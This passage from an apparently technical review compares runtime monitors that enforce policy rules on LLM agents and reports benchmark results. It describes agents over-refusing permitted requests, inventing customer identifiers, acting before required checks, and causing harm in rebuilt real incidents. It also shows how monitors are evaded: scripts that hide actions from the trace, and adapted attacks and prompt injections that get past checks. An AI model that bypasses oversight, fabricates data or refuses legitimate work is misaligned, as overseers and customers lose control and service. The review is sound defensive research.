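The researchers replayed recordings of 300 ordinary medical tasks, carried out by agents with three different sets of tools. Depending on the tools, the Cedar rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to add something to a patient's record. The researchers see these high block rates as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written checks do.

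Broader coverage probably explains part of this, but the rates are also worrying. None of these tasks was designed to make the agent violate the policy, and rules that stop nearly every new entry would make the assistant useless for much of its job. A live agent might have recovered by asking for a missing confirmation, but a recording can't show whether it would have.

The two rules that blocked calls most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before it writes anything. Either the agents almost always skipped this step, or the program that sets the flags failed to recognise it in the conversation. The block rates don't show which explanation is right. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the translation was or how many tasks the agents could still complete. They warn that developers tend to switch off protections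 that are too strict.

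## How enforcement tools check an agent's next action

Once somebody has written a rule, a program has to apply it to each call the agent proposes. Researchers have built several such programs since 2025, and one rule from customer service is enough to compare them. The agent must authenticate the customer before it shows an order, and it may show only that customer's own orders:

G(open_order(o) → O authenticated(owner(o))), for every order o.

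An agent can break this rule by opening an order before it has identified anyone, or by identifying Ana and then opening Ben's order. A monitor can catch the first violation from a record of earlier calls. To catch the second, it also has to find out who owns the order, because the call contains only an order number.

### A trigger, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language in which each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. The running rule could look like this:

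```
rule @own_orders_only
trigger open_order
check !owner_authenticated
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

When the agent is about to call open_order, AgentSpec evaluates the condition and carries out the response if the condition is true. The condition describes the violation, so it begins with "!", which means "not". `owner_authenticated` is a Python function that somebody has to write. It receives the user's request and the run so far. It would search the run for a successful customer lookup, fetch the order's owner from the database and check whether they are the same customer.

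AgentSpec has no temporal operators, so any check on earlier steps has to be written inside that function. An owner can therefore check almost anything, but can't tell from the five lines above whether the rule is right. Li and colleagues say AgentSpec can't reach evidence from elsewhere in the trace. That seems too strong, because the function does receive the trace, though the language provides no help in searching it.

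AgentSpec intervenes at three points in LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents: before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent finishes. A rule triggered by the finish can check for missing receipts. There are four possible responses:

- `stop` ends the run.
- `user_inspection` asks the user whether to proceed.
- `invoke_action` carries out an action that the owner chose in advance, much as an edit automaton inserts one.
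- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule its plan violates and lets it choose another action.

For the running rule, `stop` would end the conversation whenever the agent opened an order one step too soon. `user_inspection` would be worse because the user here is the customer, and someone who wants to read Ben's order would approve the action. With `llm_self_examine`, the agent can ask for an email address and continue.

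### Giving the rule and the run to a solver

Agent-C and VIGIL both translate the rule and the trace into logical constraints and pass them to Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of constraints can all be true at once.

Kamath and colleagues use almost exactly the running rule to introduce Agent-C. In simplified form, they write it as

before(open_order(o), true, f: find_user(email), output(f) ≠ "not found" and owner(o) = output(f))

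or "before any call that opens order o, some lookup f found a customer, and that customer owns o". The word "true" means that the rule applies to every order. The expression owner(o) is a state query, a read-only function that the tool's developer supplies and that gets its answer from the database. For each call, Agent-C records the tool, its arguments, the answers to the state queries just before the call, and the output.

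The translation into first-order logic replaces the temporal words with numbered steps:

∀t (tool(t) = open_order → ∃t′ (t′ < t and tool(t′) = find_user and output(t′) = owner(t)))

Here owner(t) is the owner of the order that the agent opens at step t. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and uses Z3 to check whether any continuation could satisfy the formula. If the only lookup returned Ana's number and the order belongs to Ben, no continuation can, because later calls can't add a lookup before the proposed call.

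Agent-C checks each tool call while the model is still generating it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so it can write other calls in place of a forbidden one. If Agent-C has access to those probabilities, as it does with open-weight models, it deletes the forbidden call and samples again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation. The providers of models such as Claude and GPT-5 don't release all the probabilities, so Agent-C has to send these models the whole prompt again. In one test conversation, a customer gives an order number and asks to return a camera. The model first generates a call to open the order, and resampling produces a call to authenticate the customer instead. If every attempt fails, Agent-C inserts a call to a tool named `emit_error`, which adds a message listing possible reasons for the failure to the model's next prompt.

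The rule above accepts only lookups by email, although the store's policy also allows a name and postcode. Joining two `before` rules with "or" almost solves this, but each rule covers the whole run, so an agent that identified one customer by email and another by name and postcode could not open orders for both. This should rarely matter in customer service.

VIGIL uses only facts from the run and has no state queries. It turns each call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and a shortened output. This makes reading a file the same action whether the agent used a shell command or a special tool. Most rules use one of six forms, which the table translates into LTLf. In the table, p, q and b stand for patterns that describe single events.

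| Form | In LTLf | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| abs(p) | G(not p) | p never happens. |
| prec(p, q) | G(p → Y O q) | p happens only after q. |
| resp(p, q) | G(p → X F q) | q follows every p. |
| bresp(p, q), with a limit n | as above, with a deadline | q follows every p within n events. |
| rslv(p, q) | G(p → (q or X F(p or q))) | The last p also satisfies q, or q follows it. |
| until(p, q, b) | G(b → not Y((not q) S p)) | After p, b may not happen until q has. |

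The repaired approval rule from the start of the report combines two of these forms. The form prec(delete, approve) requires an approval before the first deletion, and until(delete, approve, delete) requires a new approval before each later one.

A variable can tie two events together if it appears among the arguments of both. This lets VIGIL follow one file or other artifact across several calls, as in the dashcam example. The running rule doesn't fit this scheme well. The customer's number appears in the output of the lookup, the order number appears in the arguments of open_order, and neither call states who owns the order. A rule that only required some successful lookup would block the premature order but allow Ben's. An owner could add a tool, check_owner, that succeeds only if an order belongs to the authenticated customer. The rule would then be

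prec(open_order(x), successful check_owner(x)), for the same order x.

For each rule, VIGIL gives Z3 the facts of the run and one condition per event, and Z3 checks whether they contradict each other. If they do, Z3 returns a smallest set of conditions sufficient to cause the contradiction. Each condition belongs to one event, so VIGIL can report the call that broke the rule, in this example the attempt to open Ben's order. VIGIL blocks the call and returns the event. The surrounding system can then halt the run, ask a person, or restore the last checkpoint and let the agent plan again.

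VIGIL treats anything absent from the trace as not having happened, so it counts a missing check as a violation. It also relies on a language model to translate the written rules. In one case, the rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a violation when the agent moved a single appointment.

### Keeping the part of the rule that is still open

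ContrAgent, the monitor that Xiao and colleagues built, needs no solver for individual calls. It stores what remains of each formula and simplifies it after every step, a method known as formula progression. The part of the running rule about order can be written as

((not open_order) U authenticated) or G(not open_order)

and the table shows how each possible first call changes it.

| First call | What remains of the rule | Verdict |
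|---|---|---|
| search for a product | the whole formula | allowed |
| identify Ana | "true", so there is nothing left to check | allowed |
| open an order | "false" | blocked |

Each remaining formula serves as one state in an automaton. The method never falsely reports a permanent violation, but it can report one late. For example, no run can satisfy the remaining formula "eventually send a receipt, and never send a receipt", but step-by-step simplification may not reduce it to "false" until the agent tries to send a receipt.

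ContrAgent can check ownership using its context store. If the surrounding program stores the authenticated customer and adds the order's owner to each call, the rule becomes G(open_order → owner = customer). The stored customer is empty and matches no owner until somebody authenticates, so this comparison also blocks attempts to open an order before authentication. The temporal formula is then unnecessary, because the store holds the only fact about the past that matters.

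ContrAgent's most distinctive feature is that each rule is a contract with two formulas. The assumption describes what the environment must do, such as return either a valid customer number or an error for every lookup. The guarantee describes what the agent must do if the assumption holds. When something goes wrong, the report can therefore show whether the environment or the agent was at fault.

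Logically, a broken assumption releases the agent from its guarantee. During a run, this would let a faulty database disable the protection, so ContrAgent blocks if either an assumption or a guarantee is broken. When it scores a finished run, a broken assumption does excuse the agent, so an owner who puts too much into the assumptions will get inflated scores.

When ContrAgent blocks a call, it gives the model the name of the contract, a short explanation and, where possible, the call it should make instead. The owner can also have ContrAgent redirect the call to a safe alternative or escalate it to a person. ContrAgent removes the rejected call from the monitored trace, so a blocked refund doesn't count as a refund in later checks.

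ContrAgent also tests whether all the contracts can be satisfied at once, but the test can miss conflicts. Suppose one contract requires the call right after a refund to log the refund, and another requires that same call to email the customer. No single call does both. But a run without refunds satisfies both contracts, so the test finds no conflict. An owner can expose the conflict by repeating the test with the extra requirement F refund, which means that a refund happens at some point in the run.

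### A decision procedure with a proof

A monitor is itself a program and can have bugs. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, address this by writing both the rules and the program that evaluates them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. LeanGuard allows a call only if four conditions hold:

- at least one permit covers the call;
- every requirement that applies to it is true;
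- no prohibition applies to it;
- every relevant test ran without an error.

For the retail store, the requirements include that the agent has authenticated the customer and that the order belongs to that customer. LeanGuard checks these against a snapshot of the database and its own journal of earlier events. It never treats text in a tool's output as evidence, so a planted note saying the customer has already agreed has no effect.

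LeanGuard treats a missing field as an error and denies the call. This matters for an ownership rule written as "the order does not belong to somebody else". If an order's owner field is empty, a careless evaluator would find no other owner and allow the agent to open the order.

Rules about the past use the operators Y, O and S, which LeanGuard calls PREVIOUS, ONCE and SINCE. An owner can limit each operator to a time window or to events about the same person or order. With the limit to the same order, "the agent has read this order before" refers to this order, not to whichever one the agent read last.

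The central proof shows that, for every possible history, the evaluator returns "true" exactly when the formula is true under a separate mathematical definition of what the formulas mean. That definition comes from an existing Lean library for forward-looking temporal logic. To use it, Sankar and colleagues list the history from the newest event to the oldest, which turns "previous" into "next", "once" into "eventually" and "since" into "until". Lean checks the proof when somebody builds the policy, so individual calls don't need their own proofs.

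The proof rules out errors in the evaluator, such as skipping the oldest event, but not errors in the rule itself. If the rule left out the ownership requirement, LeanGuard would open Ben's order, and the proof would still be correct. The proof also doesn't cover the step that converts a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a language model did this and sometimes made mistakes, such as recording an approval without the customer's payment limit.

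LeanGuard records each allowed call before the tool runs, so if a refund times out and nobody can tell whether it went through, the agent can't simply try again. When LeanGuard denies a call, it gives the model the names of the failed rules and a hint in plain language. A separate program can search for different arguments that the policy provably allows, such as the original payment method for a refund, but so far it has been run only on recorded denials. It could not repair an order placed before authentication, because changing the arguments can't supply the missing authentication.

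### A probability in place of a verdict

The monitors described so far act when a call breaks a rule. ProbGuard (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely the agent is to break one later. An expert first chooses yes-or-no predicates, and each combination of answers counts as one state. From recorded runs, ProbGuard counts how often the agent moves from each state to each other state. It adds one to the count of every possible move so that unrecorded moves don't get a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. During a run, ProbGuard calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

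With invented numbers, the running rule could work like this. At each step, an agent that has not authenticated anybody has a 60% chance of doing so, a 30% chance of doing something harmless, and a 10% chance of opening an order too early. Assume that it never breaks the rule after authentication. The probability p of staying safe from the start then satisfies

p = 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × p + 0.1 × 0

so p = 0.6 / 0.7, or about 86%. With a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard would raise an alarm at the start of every conversation, before the agent had done anything wrong. With a threshold of 80%, it would raise none, and one step later the agent might open the order. Prediction adds little to a rule that a single call can break, because a monitor can simply block that call.

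Warning before a rule is broken is more useful when danger builds up over time. *ProbGuard* gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A warning before the limit gives the robot time to return to the kitchen. In its LangChain version, ProbGuard adds the rule, the current state and the reason for the alarm to the model's prompt, and the model decides what to do. Other versions halt the agent.

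ProbGuard also has a mathematical guarantee that, with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within a chosen margin ε of the true one, with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. The guarantee covers only the accuracy of the estimate and doesn't limit how often the agent behaves unsafely. It also assumes that the chain is a fair model of the agent, which may stop being true when the owner switches to a new language model. The driving experiments used only 30 runs per scenario, well below what the guarantee requires.

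### The six designs compared

| Tool | Rule language | Data a rule can use | Duties about the future | What the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | trigger, condition and response | whatever the Python function can fetch | a check when the agent finishes | the Python functions |
| Agent-C | before, after and sequence rules | arguments, earlier outputs, state queries | open until the end, then an error if unmet | the state queries, and that no other program changes the data meanwhile |
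| VIGIL | six temporal forms, plus a general one | events in the trace, linked by a variable | a verdict at the end of the run | a complete record and the translation of the rules |
| ContrAgent | LTLf contracts | arguments, results, stored context, counters | a required next call, or a reminder at the end | the reported events and the stored context |
| LeanGuard | Lean rules with Y, O and S | a database snapshot and a journal | only as preconditions on later calls | the program that supplies the facts |
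| ProbGuard | CTL, with probabilities | yes-or-no predicates on the current state | deadlines, by means of a countdown | the predicates and the learned model |

Agent-C and LeanGuard suit the running rule best, because both look up the order's owner in the database as part of the check. For a duty such as sending a receipt, ContrAgent does the most to get the agent to fulfil it.

The languages also differ in whether they can refer to what happens between two calls. The repaired approval rule requires that no deletion has taken place since the approval. VIGIL, ContrAgent and LeanGuard can all express this directly. Agent-C's rules compare pairs of calls and cannot refer to what happened in between, so the owner needs a workaround. Each approval could return a number that the deletion must include, and another rule could forbid two deletions from using the same number.

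### Scripts that hide what they do

Suppose the customer-service agent also has a shell. It writes a script that connects to the order database and prints every order, then runs it. The trace contains a call that writes a file and a call that runs it, but no open_order call. The running rule is true at every step, although the agent now has every customer's orders.

In tests by Li and colleagues, VIGIL missed a policy violation when an agent ran a script named `secure_archive.py`. The script packed a file into an archive and immediately deleted the original, although the policy required an integrity check between the two steps. The archive was also unencrypted, because the command that should have set a password had no effect. Both steps took place inside the script, so VIGIL had only one event to check, "run the script".

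Better logic can't solve this, because the trace doesn't contain the missing events. The owner can instead have the monitor read the script before it runs. AgentSpec does this for Python code. One of its rules checks for programs that fetch a page from an unlisted website and print the contents. But no program can determine in every case what another program will do, and a script can build a command from harmless-looking pieces or download it while running.

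LeanGuard refuses any call whose effects it can't determine, including general shell commands. This solves the problem of unchecked calls for an agent that handles returns, but it would make a coding agent almost useless. ProbGuard reads the state of the environment rather than the calls, so it could detect that a script had deleted a file, but only after the deletion.

The most reliable remedy is to limit what the script can reach. If the database returns only the authenticated customer's orders, a script gets the same answer as open_order would. As in the Replit accident, the check then applies to every route to the data. This works only if the agent cannot choose which customer the database treats as authenticated or find a password that gives wider access.

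### What "100% conformance" covers

Kamath and colleagues report that Agent-C achieves 100% conformance, and they support this with two theorems. By the first, if a trace complies with the rules and Agent-C lets the model add a call, the longer trace also complies. By the second, every run that ends normally complies.

For an unfinished run, "complies" means only that there is no permanent violation, so a run with a refund and no receipt yet still complies. When the model tries to end the run, Agent-C runs the solver again, this time with no further calls allowed. If the receipt is still missing, the run ends in a separate error state, which the theorem about whole runs doesn't cover. Agent-C reports the missing receipt but doesn't ensure the customer gets one.

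The theorems are about the formal rules, the recorded calls and the facts the tools report.

| What happens | Does the guarantee prevent it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls open_order for Ben's order. | yes | The state query returns Ben as the owner. |
| The same call, but the rule's author forgot to compare the owner. | no | The call complies with the rule as written. |
| The same call, but the database lists Ana as the owner by mistake. | no | The solver works with the wrong fact. |
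| A script reads Ben's order. | no | The trace contains no open_order call. |
| Another tool returns Ben's address, and the agent repeats it in a reply. | no | The rule covers a tool call, not the text of replies. |
| The agent refuses to open Ana's own order. | no | An agent that opens nothing can't break the rule. |

LeanGuard's guarantee has similar limits. Sankar and colleagues checked their finished runs against the same rules that LeanGuard enforces and found no forbidden call that took effect. They note that this holds "by construction", since LeanGuard passes on only calls its rules allow. This check can reveal a bug in the monitor or a call that bypassed it, but not a missing or mistaken rule. Finding those requires judging the runs by a separate standard, such as the final state of the database or a person's reading of the original policy.

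## What enforcement achieved in experiments

Experiments with these monitors are informative mainly when they measure something other than compliance with the monitor's own rules, such as whether alarms match independent labels or whether agents still finish their tasks. Most results are encouraging, but one study seems to contradict the rest: blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. Differences in what each monitor checked and what the researchers counted as a violation explain much of the conflict.

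### Recognising violations in recorded runs

In the simplest test, a monitor checks finished runs whose violations are already known. Recall is the share of violations it flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 labelled runs from two benchmarks for agent skills. It missed about one violation in 24 (95.8% recall), and about one in ten of its alarms was false (89.6% precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 15.8 points higher than that of the strongest competing tool. They also ran it on 216 runs of skills published by NVIDIA, Databricks and others, and confirmed violations in 34 of them (16%). One of these violations revealed a defect in how NVIDIA's skills work together, which the company's maintainer acknowledged.

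Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 records of agent behaviour, 301 of them unsafe. It had 97.0% precision and 87.0% recall, missing about 39 unsafe records. Its F1 score was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for the human baseline. The rules came from the benchmark's own list of risks, which probably raised its scores. Xiao and colleagues describe the missed records as semantic rather than procedural, meaning the danger lay in what a text said, not in which calls the agent made.

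A different weakness appeared in a larger set of recordings from SOPBench, which tests whether agents follow written operating procedures in seven customer-service domains, such as banking and healthcare. ContrAgent's rules caught 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models. False alarms occurred in fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models. When Xiao and colleagues corrected the most influential proposition by hand, recall rose only to 75.4%. The misses therefore came from gaps in the rules rather than errors in interpreting the runs.

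What a benchmark records also limits which rules can be tested. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an offline study of two security benchmarks, concludes that rules about an agent's history need reliable provenance data and benchmarks that record enough of each run.

### Live tests in customer service

In a live test, the agent can respond when the monitor refuses a call. Xiao and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 SOPBench tasks in each domain. The procedure permits some requests and forbids others. "Success" is the share of permitted requests that the agent completes, and "safety" is the share of forbidden requests that it doesn't carry out.

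| Set-up | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The rise in safety from 32% to 98% overstates the benefit of enforcement, because the agent in the first row had not been told about the procedure. Compared with an agent that had the procedure in its prompt, ContrAgent improved safety by only 4 percentage points but success by 26, because the prompted agent refused many permitted requests. The gap in success was widest for long procedures. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed 18% of permitted requests, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them.

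Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Safety with the prompt fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent kept it at 98%. Success with ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, because a monitor can block a weak agent's unsafe actions but can't make it better at completing tasks.

The 98% is hard to reconcile with the result on the recordings, where the same rules caught only 55% of 95 unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The live tasks may have depended less on rules that the library lacked. An owner should probably not expect 98% if nobody has checked that the rule library is complete.

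Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Conformance, or how closely agents followed the formal rules, rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Utility also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The next table compares Agent-C with two other tools on open-weight models. One of these tools, DynaGuard, uses a language model to check the agent's output against a policy.

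| Tool | Average conformance, open-weight models | Utility, Qwen3-32B on retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

The 100% follows from Agent-C's design, so utility is the more informative column. Kamath and colleagues count a task towards utility only if the agent completes it and complies with the policy. An unmonitored agent that breaks a rule to make a refund gets no credit for it, so a monitor can raise utility just by getting the agent to make the same refund properly. The gains don't necessarily mean that agents finished more tasks.

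Hong and colleagues measured task completion as well as violations on the three benchmarks whose policies they had analysed. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents violated enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of tasks. Checks in code eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, a better model, also cut the share of τ²-Bench runs with a violation from 52% to 20%.

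Newer versions have since replaced GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A current model would probably break fewer rules without a monitor, so adding one would improve safety less. The safety figures with a monitor should change less with newer models, because the monitor applies the same rules to any model.

### What happens after a refusal

Hong and colleagues suggest that agents complete more tasks because they can learn from a refusal what went wrong and try again, instead of finishing with the wrong result. Sankar and colleagues tested this more directly. They ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-Bench tasks under three conditions. The first had no monitor. In the second, LeanGuard refused forbidden calls and returned only a message that the call had not run. In the third, the message also included the violated rule and a hint.

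| Measure | No monitor | Refusal only | Refusal with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs that a language model flagged as breaking the policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Refused calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions that the agent later carried out properly | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

A monitor that refused calls without giving reasons lowered task completion by a statistically significant 3.8 points compared with no monitor. When the monitor gave reasons, completion fell by 1.8 points, which could be chance. Agents also repeated forbidden calls less often when they were given reasons. This fits Hong and colleagues' explanation, although the difference in completion between the two monitored versions could also be chance.

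The 9.1% recovery rate is low partly because many refused actions should never go through. If a ticket is non-refundable, for example, the correct response to a refused refund is to tell the customer so. The rate counts these cases together with ones where the agent only had to ask for a confirmation.

Sankar and colleagues ran their search for corrected arguments on 252 recorded refusals caused by an argument's value. It found a correction for 88 of them, in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 22 of those 88 cases, the agent had later made the corrected call itself, and 16 of the 22 tasks succeeded, compared with only 7 of the other 66. Supplying the correction during the run might therefore help.

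The agents also rarely did serious harm without a monitor. They made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect and changed data, in 28 of 1,390 runs (2%). LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls across the two monitored versions, but these include malformed calls, premature lookups and repeated attempts, so the total is much higher than the number of harmful calls it prevented.

### Protection that also stops the work

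Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The attackers' instructions came either from the user (direct attacks) or from text the agent read (indirect attacks). The agents could read the customer's own records and public data but had no permission to change anything.

| Outcome, all five models | No monitor | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
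| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Most of the lost tasks required a change that the agents had no permission to make, so these losses resulted from the chosen policy rather than from monitoring in general. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely need changes, direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while agents completed about 75% of ordinary tasks both with and without LeanGuard. A company whose agents must book trips or place trades would have to grant more permissions, and its protection would be weaker than these figures suggest.

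LeanGuard was much less effective against attacks that do harm through the agent's reply. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded in 41.0% of runs without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

### The verifier tax

The survey by Dantas and colleagues brought the discouraging 94% result to a wider audience. They call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules and cite a study of household agents in which monitoring cut unsafe actions by 65%. But they explain the 94% result by saying that the agents found other unsafe routes, and they note that this rests on a single study and needs replication.

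*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench. In the version with a safety verifier, the same model planned each step, proposed a call and then judged the call against the policy. If the verifier rejected a call, the agent could revise it. A separate script checked the finished runs for violations. The table shows the share of all tasks that agents completed, and the share that they completed without any violation.

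| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Almost no task was both safe and correct without a verifier, so the verifier can't have caused the low figures. If anything, it slightly improved them. The "tax" in the title is mainly extra computing, since the versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as the plain agent.

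The verifier made so little difference because it checked for different violations from the ones the agents committed. The most common was inventing an identifier. In one retail run, a customer didn't want to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. According to Sah and colleagues, the lookup accepted this and the task counted as completed. The verifier was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer, so it let such lookups through. The summary "found other unsafe routes" is slightly misleading, because the agents took this unsafe route with or without the verifier.

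A rule could cover it:

G(lookup(x) → O stated(x)), for every name, email address or postcode x,

where "stated" means that the customer has typed x in the conversation. Ordinary code can check this by comparing text. Sah and colleagues propose a similar check, in which a program rejects any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session, but they haven't tested it.

Two other explanations matter little. After three rejections in a row, the agent's last proposal went through anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs, under 1.5% of those with a verifier. A rejection also didn't usually ruin the task. Agents completed 18.7% of runs in which the verifier rejected something, compared with 21.3% of runs without rejections or tool errors. Completion fell to 7.7% only in runs with both rejections and tool errors.

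The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in retail, and Sah and colleagues describe it in one place as a share of forbidden calls and in another as a share of runs. The claim that this model never recovers from a safety rejection in retail is based on three cases.

The study shows that a monitor is of little use if its rules miss the most common violation. It provides less evidence about monitors written in code, since the verifier was a small language model checking its own proposals. It also provides little evidence about stronger agents, because both models failed more than 70% of the tasks even when violations were not counted against them. By comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.8% of its tasks in compliance with Agent-C's rules before Agent-C enforced them.

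### Successful runs that break a rule

How often agents break rules depends on who is counting. All the figures below come from agents without a monitor on τ-bench or τ²-Bench.

| Study | Agent | What counted as a violation | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues | five Qwen models | a forbidden call that changed data | 2% of runs |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-5 | a breach of a safety or security requirement | 20% of runs |
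| Kamath and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | a breach of the formal rules on tool calls | about 23% of tasks |
| Xiao and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | text and a tool call in the same turn | 97–99% of successful runs |
| Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | any violation, including invented identifiers | all successful runs |

Xiao and colleagues scored 4,464 recorded runs against 37 policy rules. τ²-Bench normally scores only the final database, and a strict version of its score counts a task as solved only if all four attempts succeed. By that score, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. When the attempts also had to follow every rule, the share fell to zero in every domain.

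The strict score is zero almost entirely because of one rule. All three policies forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, and nearly every successful run broke this rule. Without it, the strict score is between 19% and 59%, not far below the score that ignores rules. Writing "let me check that for you" while looking up an order harms nobody, so an owner who sees only the zero would worry about the wrong problem.

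Other violations in successful runs are more serious. In telecoms, OpenAI's o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful runs. The outcome was right, but the policy required the lookup first, and acting without that information could lead to a wrong action with another customer.

A benchmark that adds all violations together is therefore a poor measure of safety. It would be more useful to report violations of each rule separately, as Xiao and colleagues also do, and let the owner decide which rules matter.

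### Rebuilding real incidents with a control

Benchmark tasks show how agents behave in situations that researchers invented. Wang and colleagues instead rebuilt real incidents with a system called ROGUE-AI, which works in four steps:

1. Language-model agents turn an incident report into a claim with five parts: the task, the environment, a hazard in it, the action the agent took and the harm that followed.
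2. A coding agent builds an offline copy of the situation, together with a matched control that should differ only in lacking the hazard. For Replit, the hazard is the shared database.
3. Code checks both versions. A scripted reckless agent has to cause the harm in the incident version and never in the control, and a careful one has to cause none in either.
4. The models under test do the task in both versions, three times each. Code then inspects the files, database or payments to decide whether harm occurred, and ignores what the agent says about it.

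If H is the hazard and h the harm, the quantity of interest for a model M is

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(not H)]

or the probability of harm when the experimenter puts the hazard in, minus the probability when the experimenter leaves it out. A single rebuilt accident can't show this difference, because the agent might have caused the same harm without the hazard.

The team built 108 such replications of 96 incidents. Without defences, five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions that contained the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions that did not.

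| Model | Harm with the hazard |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% |

Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications, but that figure includes older models and repaired replications. In the main runs, the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53%). Newer models may cause less harm. On a subset of 63 replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models.

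Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. This helps an owner writing rules, because a monitor can check whether a database is shared with the live site, whichever model runs the agent.

Another experiment shows that telling the model about a rule isn't enough to prevent harm. On the replications that each model failed most often, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. Restating the rule in the user's message left the rate at 67% to 80%. Following each tool output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence cut the rate to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. But a program that can recognise the hazard well enough to write that warning could usually block the action too.

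### Four kinds of defence

Wang and colleagues also ran about half of the replications with defences. Tool-layer checks include lists of allowed actions, spending caps and credentials with limited powers, and most of them correspond to "always" formulas about a single call. Confirmation is the approval rule from the start of the report, and data-flow tracking supplies provenance labels. Where possible, they also tested a version of the incident adapted to get around the defence. The table shows their results summed across the five models.

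| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Tool-layer checks | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Tool-layer checks kept harm to 4% until the same action took a different form. Harm then rose to 28%, which is within the range for agents with no defence, although that range comes from a different set of replications. The adapted versions succeeded where a check matched the form of an action rather than its effect, a gap Schneider warned about. This gap matters most to an owner who expects attackers. In an accident nobody is trying to get around the check, so the 4% figure is more relevant.

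Even that figure is probably optimistic, because the defences came from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. It measures how well rules prevent repeats of known incidents, and some of those rules might not have been possible to write beforehand.

Data-flow tracking held up better because it follows where data came from, which stays the same when an action changes form. It failed in three of the 62 adapted sessions (5%), all with Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With so few sessions, the true rate could easily be two or three times as high.

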